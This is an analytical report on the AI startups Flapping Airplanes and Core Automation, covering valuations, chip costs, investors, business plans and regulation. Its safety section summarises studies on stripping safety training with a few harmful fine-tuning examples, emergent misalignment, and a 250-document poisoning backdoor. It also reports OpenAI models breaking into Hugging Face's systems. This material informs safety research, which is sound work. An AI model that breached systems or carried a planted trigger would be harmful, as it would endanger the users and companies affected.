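post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new investment

| Round | Share sold if the valuation is post-money | Share sold if it is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes, January | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Flapping Airplanes, October | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| Core Automation, first round | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Core Automation, under discussion in May | 7.5% to 12.5% | 7.0% to 11.1% |

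Flapping Airplanes' valuation quadrupled in nine months, but the value of its early investors' shares rose by less. If both valuations are post-money, the January investors paid $180 million for 12% of the company. The new shares issued in October reduced their stake to 10%, which would be worth $600 million, or 3.3 times what they paid. The valuation rose faster because it includes the $1 billion that the new investors put in.

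On the same assumption, the October investors valued the company at $5 billion before their investment. The valuation reported in July was also $5 billion, so the July talks may have been about the same deal, with the new money excluded from that figure.

Nobody has offered $6 billion for the whole company, and a high valuation is less risky for investors than it looks. Investors in startups usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees are paid anything. The terms at Flapping Airplanes are not public, but suppose they are the usual ones and a larger company buys the startup for $1.2 billion. The investors could take back their full $1.18 billion, leaving about $20 million for everyone else.

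### How many chips the money can rent

According to TBPN Digest, Flapping Airplanes planned to spend most of its first $180 million on compute. Rental prices vary with the type of chip, the length of the contract and the size of the order. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for an Nvidia H100, renting one for a year costs $26,280:

$1 billion ÷ $26,280 ≈ 38,000 chips

At $2 an hour the company could rent 57,000 H100s, and at $4 it could rent about 29,000. All of these figures are far below the 200,000 that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would need, so the company could not train a conventional model of that size in the usual time even if it spent the entire October round on chips.

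The largest technology companies spend far more. An October 2026 report in Fortune put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together they could spend $1 billion about every 12 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because capital spending includes buildings and other equipment, and a company that buys a chip can use it for years.

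Research on data efficiency needs much less than this. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 408,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.2 million at $3 an hour. If Core Automation spent nothing on salaries, its $100 million could rent about 3,800 H100s for a year, enough to finish one such run every four and a half days. A hundredfold saving in data should be detectable in much smaller models, so lack of money is unlikely to stop either company from finding a large effect, though it could stop them from using it to build a leading model.

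If Flapping Airplanes spread its $1.18 billion evenly over the ten years that its investors say some research may take, it would have $118 million a year, enough to rent about 4,500 H100s if it paid no salaries. It will probably spend faster than that and need to raise more long before the ten years are up.

### Why investors chose research over scaling

Cahn describes a disagreement in AI between scaling and research. People on the scaling side expect larger versions of today's language models to lead to AGI, and want to put as much of society's resources into them as the economy can spare. People on the research side think AGI is two or three breakthroughs away, so more money should go to long projects. A company that puts compute first will favour work that produces results in one or two years, while one that puts research first will also start projects that may take five to ten.

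He admits that the two sides overlap, because researchers need chips and a breakthrough would make each chip more useful. His case for Flapping Airplanes is based as much on the neglect of unpopular ideas as on a shortage of data, so it would still make sense if the data hadn't run out.

A company that makes many unlikely bets can have a good chance overall. If it tries 20 ideas and each has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is:

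1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

However, the ideas may not be independent. They might all assume, for example, that large data savings are possible without an impractical amount of compute. If that assumption has a 25% chance of being true, and each idea has a 20% chance of working if it is, each idea still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works falls to about 25%, and trying more ideas would hardly raise it. Flapping Airplanes would do better to test ideas that rest on different assumptions, which fits its refusal to settle on one technical path.

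The price matters as much as the odds. If the company will be worth nothing when it fails, an investor breaks even on average when:

value if it succeeds = valuation ÷ chance of success

A company with a 5% chance of success would have to be worth $30 billion if it succeeded to justify the January price, and $120 billion to justify the October price. For comparison, the software company Databricks was worth $134 billion in late 2025. If investors also want a return of 15% a year over ten years, the October figure rises to about $485 billion, and it would be higher if the company sold more shares in that time.

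The 5% chance is only an example, and investors may have become more optimistic between January and October. If the target were still $30 billion, as in January, they would have to think the chance had risen from 5% to 20% to justify the October price. The company published no data-efficiency result in that time, but it did demonstrate its chip software, which investors could value even if the research on learning fails.

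Much of the investors' confidence seems to be in the founders. Cahn and Index Ventures both wrote that some founders, including the Spectors, are worth backing whatever they are building. Low's repost describes Ben Spector approaching investors without a conventional pitch deck, an idea for a hit product or any near-term plan to make money. But he had a record of spotting talent, and GV puts the combined value of companies from his incubator, including Cursor and Mercor, at more than $50 billion. Investors commonly choose very young companies by their founders, but this makes the investments weak evidence that the company's ideas about learning are right.

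Firms that funded the established AI laboratories are also backing Flapping Airplanes. GV argues that this shows large opportunities remain in AI, but the firms may instead want protection in case something replaces the models they have already funded.

### What similar laboratories have raised

Flapping Airplanes is one of dozens of companies the press calls neolabs, which raise money for AI research before they have a product. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, a post by the AI investor Radical Ventures, counts more than 40 that together raised $40 billion over three years. The average is no more than $1 billion each, but a few large companies raised much of the total.

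| Company | Aim | Money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | AI that is far more capable than people and safe | $3 billion raised in total | $32 billion |
| Reflection AI | An open-source model | $2 billion raised, October 2025 | $8 billion |
| Humans& | AI that helps people work together | $480 million raised, January 2026 | $4.48 billion |
| Recursive Superintelligence | AI that improves itself | At least $500 million raised | $4 billion pre-money |
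| Flourish | Energy-efficient AI inspired by the brain | About $500 million sought, May 2026 | $2.5 billion under discussion in April |

The first three rows come from Low's repost. The terms for Recursive Superintelligence come from The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*, which reported that demand might increase the round to $1 billion. The price for Flourish comes from Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), and the amount from Stanciuc.

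By these standards, Flapping Airplanes' terms are fairly ordinary. Reflection AI sold between 20% and 25% of its equity. Humans& sold about 11% if its $4.48 billion valuation includes the $480 million it raised, as the figures suggest. Recursive Superintelligence sold 11%, or 20% if it took the full $1 billion. AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, the same amount Flapping Airplanes raised in October.

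Core Automation's first round is small for this group, but some research companies have raised less. Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs raised $50 million, as did Inception, which the Stanford professor Stefano Ermon founded to build diffusion models for text and code. There is published evidence that diffusion models can learn from less data, but Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation had no such evidence of their own when they raised far more. Investors evidently give more weight to the size of the possible gain and the people pursuing it than to results.

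Some of the same investors appear repeatedly. GV and Lux had both agreed to be major investors in Flourish, which shares Flapping Airplanes' interest in the brain and in efficiency. GV also led the round for Recursive Superintelligence, which competes with Core Automation in trying to automate AI research. An investor with several such stakes needs only one to succeed, whereas most employees have shares in only one company.

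### The case against companies without products

In December 2025, Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi called billion-dollar valuations for companies with no revenue a bubble (Lichtenberg, 2025). Drug developers are often worth a lot before they sell anything, but they usually have patents and a series of trials that help investors decide whether to continue. Neither Flapping Airplanes nor Core Automation has published comparable milestones, so investors have little to judge them by besides private demonstrations and each team's reputation.

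Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital makes a more specific objection in Clark's article. He expects most neolabs to improve only slightly on what exists, which he thinks will not matter. This is a serious problem for Core Automation, because customers already depend on the established models and would switch only to a much better architecture. The objection applies less to Flapping Airplanes' chip software, because a customer with a large computing bill could reasonably pay for even a 10% saving without changing models.

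Even a big discovery might not benefit the company that made it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. A new loss function could be even easier to copy, since it may fit on one line, and Flapping Airplanes has said it plans to build in public. Secrecy would help only until employees took what they knew to other labs, and it would make it hard to recruit researchers who want to publish.

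Sacra thinks Core Automation needs the current method to reach its limits before OpenAI, Anthropic and Google absorb similar ideas. Customers have little reason to try something new while transformers keep improving quickly, but if that progress stalls, the large laboratories will have good reason to move people and chips to continual learning and new architectures. The best outcome for Core Automation is probably to make its discovery while its rivals are still doing well enough to ignore it.

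Researchers can also leave for better pay, and Low's repost mentions offers of more than $300 million for individual AI experts. In January 2026, OpenAI hired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had helped found the neolab Thinking Machines. Another of its founders had gone to Meta a few months earlier. Dave Munichiello of GV said he wants to know whether founders will stay for ten years, or whether they "have four houses that they need to pay". Core Automation is at greater risk of losing researchers than Flapping Airplanes because it has hired from the laboratories that make such offers.

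Core Automation's first valuation of $1 billion equaled about three of the largest pay offers, and Flapping Airplanes' $1.5 billion valuation in January equaled five. Offers that high give investors some protection, because a larger company might still pay a good part of those amounts for the team if the research fails. A sale of the team would be much less likely to cover a $6 billion valuation.

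### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia, which makes the chips that laboratories like these need, reportedly owns part of both companies. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) describes unprecedented investment in AI startups by established technology suppliers in early 2024 and finds that this pattern has since intensified.

Nvidia's investment in a laboratory could pay off even if the research produced nothing, because the laboratory's spending on chips can lead to sales for Nvidia. In a hypothetical case, Nvidia invests $20 million in a laboratory that spends $60 million on rented chips over the next few years, and the cloud company that rents them out spends half of that on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia would make $30 million in sales, though only part of that would be profit, and would still own its shares in the laboratory. Nvidia's backing is therefore weaker evidence that the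 science is promising than an investment from a firm that sells nothing to the laboratory.

Sacra argues that Nvidia's investments tie funding closely to access to chips, and that a closer relationship with Nvidia could speed up Core Automation's research. It also warns that a few suppliers increasingly control the supply of chips, and that a jump in rental prices would make the company run out of money sooner.

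Nvidia's investment in Flapping Airplanes could reduce its own chip sales, because the startup wants customers to get more work from each chip, and they might then buy fewer. But if Asher Spector is right that demand for AI will outrun the supply of chips, Nvidia can still sell every chip it makes, and better software would make its chips more attractive than a competitor's.

### How each company hopes to earn money

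In January, Flapping Airplanes was deliberately putting off revenue. According to TBPN Digest, Aidan Smith said that serving customers would take energy away from research. The founders hoped to eventually serve businesses that have less training data than AI suppliers ask for, and whose own teams are disappointed with what they can build with the data they have. They mentioned robotics, scientific discovery and financial trading, and The Decoder also listed retail.

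Such businesses would value a model that could learn their work from a few hundred records. It would also be cheap to adapt for each new customer, whereas hiring experts to prepare training data can cost more than a small customer would pay. But this plan depends entirely on a discovery the company may never make.

By October, Flapping Airplanes' chip software had become a second possible source of income. EconoTimes describes a single program that coordinates work across many chips and can be used for training models, running them and other computing jobs. A 10% improvement might save Anthropic almost $4 billion a year. If Flapping Airplanes could charge a tenth of that, one customer of Anthropic's size would bring in nearly $400 million a year.

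But customers of that size can afford to write the software themselves, as Cursor did for its own training. Smaller customers have more reason to buy it but save less. Selling it could also distract the company, which Smith wanted to avoid, because customers expect support and fixes, and these would have to come from the engineers who make unusual experiments run quickly. Still, selling the software is the more dependable of the two plans because it needs no breakthrough in learning.

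Core Automation wants to automate its own research first, then office work more broadly, and eventually industry. As of May 2026, Sacra had found no public product, price list or way to sign up. Sacra guesses that the company will charge businesses for access to its models, for subscriptions to specialised software or for each task an agent completes.

Core Automation's first product might be its own research tools. Sacra suggests that agents built to review papers and run experiments could also be useful to firms in drug development, materials or semiconductors. Core Automation would enter that market late, because FutureHouse already offers research agents for biology and OpenAI's research agent reaches hundreds of millions of users through OpenAI's existing products.

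A model that keeps learning would be harder for rivals to match. Sacra thinks customers might pay more for a system that improves with use than for one that doesn't. They would also find it hard to leave, because a competitor's model would lack what this one had learned about their work. But private copies are expensive to run, so unless Core Automation can share most of the parameters across customers, only customers with a lot of work to automate could afford one.

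## What such systems would mean for safety testing and regulation

Governments and AI developers designed their main safeguards for models that need huge amounts of compute and text and don't change after release. Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation hope to build models that don't fit this description. Until they do, predictions of how well the safeguards would work have to extrapolate from the rules as written and from experiments on ordinary models.

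### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers want to identify the most capable models before anyone can use them, and training compute is easy to measure in advance. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or foreseeing that it will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. It must then report incidents and do adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

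California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to publish a report on each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

Suppose a developer trains a model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token. At six operations per parameter per token, training on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The table shows what would happen if a new method needed a hundredth of the text, assuming chips cost $3 an hour and run at 40% of their rated speed.

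| Training text | Compute per token | Total operations | Above the EU threshold | Above California's | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion tokens | Standard | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | $250 million |
| 200 billion tokens | 100 times standard | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | $250 million |
| 200 billion tokens | 10 times standard | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | $25 million |
| 200 billion tokens | Standard | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No | $2.5 million |

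Known methods for training on less data use more compute than training on fresh text, so they would not help a developer avoid these rules. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Only a method that saved both data and compute would bring a very capable model below the thresholds, and such a method would also let many more organisations afford to train one.

The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. One of these, according to *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026), is having more than 10,000 registered business users. But the Commission would first have to find out about the model, and a laboratory that used it only for research would have no business users. SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone, although a state agency must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether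 to update the definition.

If a model keeps learning after release, regulators must also decide whether to count the compute used for that learning. The EU Act's introductory text describes training compute as what a developer uses to improve a model before deployment. If later learning counted too, the model in the table trained with the least compute would pass 10²⁵ operations about five months after release, assuming it learned from 10 billion tokens a day. SB 53 does count later fine-tuning by the developer.

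The Commission is under pressure to change its compute threshold for a different reason. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, which dates from 2023. That is an argument for raising the threshold, but a higher one would make efficient models even easier to miss. Better criteria based on what models can do would help more, but the Commission planned to review the compute threshold this year and gave the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026).

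### Keeping dangerous material out of the training text

Some developers remove text about subjects such as biological weapons before training. This protects the public only if it is hard to teach the model that material afterwards.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered automatically to remove material that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filter added less than 1% to the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

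At 10,000 tokens a paper, 300 million tokens is about 30,000 scientific papers. If a new method needed 100 times less text, 300 papers might have the same effect. If it needed 100,000 times less, a few pages might be enough. No experiment has tested this, and an improvement in pretraining may not carry over to learning from small amounts of new text. But a model that could learn an insurance company's procedures from a few documents could probably learn a laboratory procedure the same way.

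The filtered models could already use dangerous information when it was in their prompts. A model that learned from its conversations could keep that information and pass it on to other users.

Filtering dangerous material out before training might get easier, though. If 0.1% of a 20-trillion-token dataset is dangerous and a filter catches 99% of it, about 200 million dangerous tokens get through. With a dataset a hundredth of the size, only 2 million would get through, but an efficient model might learn as much from them, so the same filter would give about the same protection. But the developer could spend 100 times as much on checking each document for the same total cost. Even a more careful filter couldn't stop a model from working out dangerous facts from harmless chemistry and biology, and a more efficient learner would presumably be better at this.

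### Tests before release

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and the results are reliable only while its parameters stay the same.

A small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards somewhat.

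The changes can spread beyond the subject of the new training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original model never did. The same code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, so the model seems to have learned something about its own character from the apparent deceit.

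Training on 500 of the examples had a much weaker effect. A more efficient learner might pick up the same bad character from far fewer. Or it might learn only the narrower lesson, as a person who cuts corners in one job doesn't usually become hostile to everyone. The experiment doesn't show which would happen, so it is important to run similar tests early on any new learning method.

People could also deliberately corrupt a model that keeps learning. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its prompt. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on far more clean text. Gibberish is a mild failure, but 250 documents is a small number for a model that learns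 from the public every day.

Developers and regulators have proposed several ways to retest a model that changes:

- Anthropic's 2024 safety policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning. Counting effective compute would catch an efficient model that a raw threshold missed, but a model that changed daily would go through about 180 versions in six months.
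- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to set points at which they will run lighter tests, based on factors such as time, training compute or wider access.
- US medical regulators let the maker of an AI device get a plan for future changes approved in advance, including how it will test them. The EU Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. Those rules will apply in stages from December 2027 to August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

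The medical approach suits a narrow product, such as a model that reads X-rays, because its maker can specify what the model may learn and check each update against the same labelled images. A general assistant could learn almost anything from its users, so an advance list of permitted changes would be either very long or too vague to enforce.

A developer could instead collect what a model learns in a separate copy, run automatic tests on that copy and release it only if it passed, keeping the previous version as a backup. Cursor's two-hour update cycle for Tab shows that frequent releases are practical for a narrow model. However, users would have to wait for the released model to include what they had taught it, and each customer's private copy would need a separate set of tests.

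Testing a learning model also takes more than repeating the old tests more often. The model could learn from the test questions, so the tester would have to switch learning off or test a copy and discard it afterwards. With learning off, the test can't show how the model changes with experience. A better test might put many copies through months of simulated work, including attempts to corrupt them, then measure how far their behaviour had drifted.

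Regulators could not do much of this themselves. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough evaluation took five people four weeks, and all 36 did nothing else, they could finish about 80 a year, while a single model that changed every day would produce 365 versions.

### Limits on AI that improves AI

Core Automation's plan to automate its own research could bring it under proposed US laws before it has a model to sell. The broadest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’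 ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece. Another is a system's ability to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Core Automation would very probably fall under this bill. The company says publicly that it intends to automate AI research, and a model that changes its own parameters while in use arguably modifies its own functions. The bill would forbid people to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally, so investors could be liable too.

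The bill's definition of superintelligence might also be a problem for Flapping Airplanes. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines the term to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. That is close to the usual meaning of AGI, which is the stated aim of the laboratory Cahn described. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty.

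Reason magazine objects that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists, because the bill's sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research. This is a good objection if the ban covers what a system can do, regardless of how people use it. But research agents may already be speeding up AI progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. A rule that required proof of harm first might come too late to slow this progress.

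Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it could win some Republican support.

Representative Ro Khanna planned a different bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Stan (2026), who had not seen the bill's text, reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would also place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory.

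Whether Khanna's ban would cover Core Automation depends on how much people do in each cycle. In the process Sacra describes, people still review the agents' work, so a lawyer could argue that the researchers are improving the model and the agents are their tools. That argument would get weaker as the company automated more of the review, so a clear rule would need to specify which decisions a person must make. Even if the rule didn't apply to Core Automation directly, it could cause the company to lose access to the agents it rents from larger laboratories.

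A third bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only monitor automated research. It would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems develop new models and to test for this before release, according to Rep. George Whitesides' office (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Federal evaluators could also ask developers how much AI work they complete without human review. But the bill builds on testing agreements between laboratories and the government, so a small company without such an agreement might not have to report anything. The bill is probably the easiest of the three to pass because it has a sponsor from each party and does not include a ban.

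The EU's AI Act may already cover some in-house research systems. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume the Act exempts models they never release. Such models can also cause harm outside the company. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI found that the model with the broadest confirmed role was one it used only internally.

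For now, Core Automation can largely decide how much independence to give its research agents. However capable their models became, SB 53 would not require either startup to publish a safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million. That could take years. A voluntary policy would be most useful if it covered what state law doesn't: when to test a model that is cheap to train, who approves changes to a model that keeps learning, and which experiments agents may run without a person's permission.

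### Safety problems that could get easier

Learning from few examples would also make mistakes easier to correct. After Betley and colleagues published their results, researchers at OpenAI found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples largely corrected its behaviour. With a more efficient method, ten carefully chosen examples might be enough. Developers could then rely on a few experts who had thought hard about a difficult case, instead of thousands of hurried judgements. This helps most when the developer controls the model, because once the parameters are public, anyone can download them and remove the correction just as efficiently.

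Developers would also need less scraped text. The 2025 Common Pile paper describes an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens from it. The models performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. A developer that needed only 200 billion tokens could choose the best tenth of those 2 trillion and avoid many disputes with authors and publishers.

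Systems that learn from less data could either help or harm privacy. A business could train a useful model on its own records without sending them to an outside developer, and a general model would need fewer people's personal data. But today's models are less likely to remember a name or phone number that appears only once in their training text than one that appears many times. A model that learned reliably from a single example might remember both, so developers would have to be more careful about the data they used, even though they used less of it.
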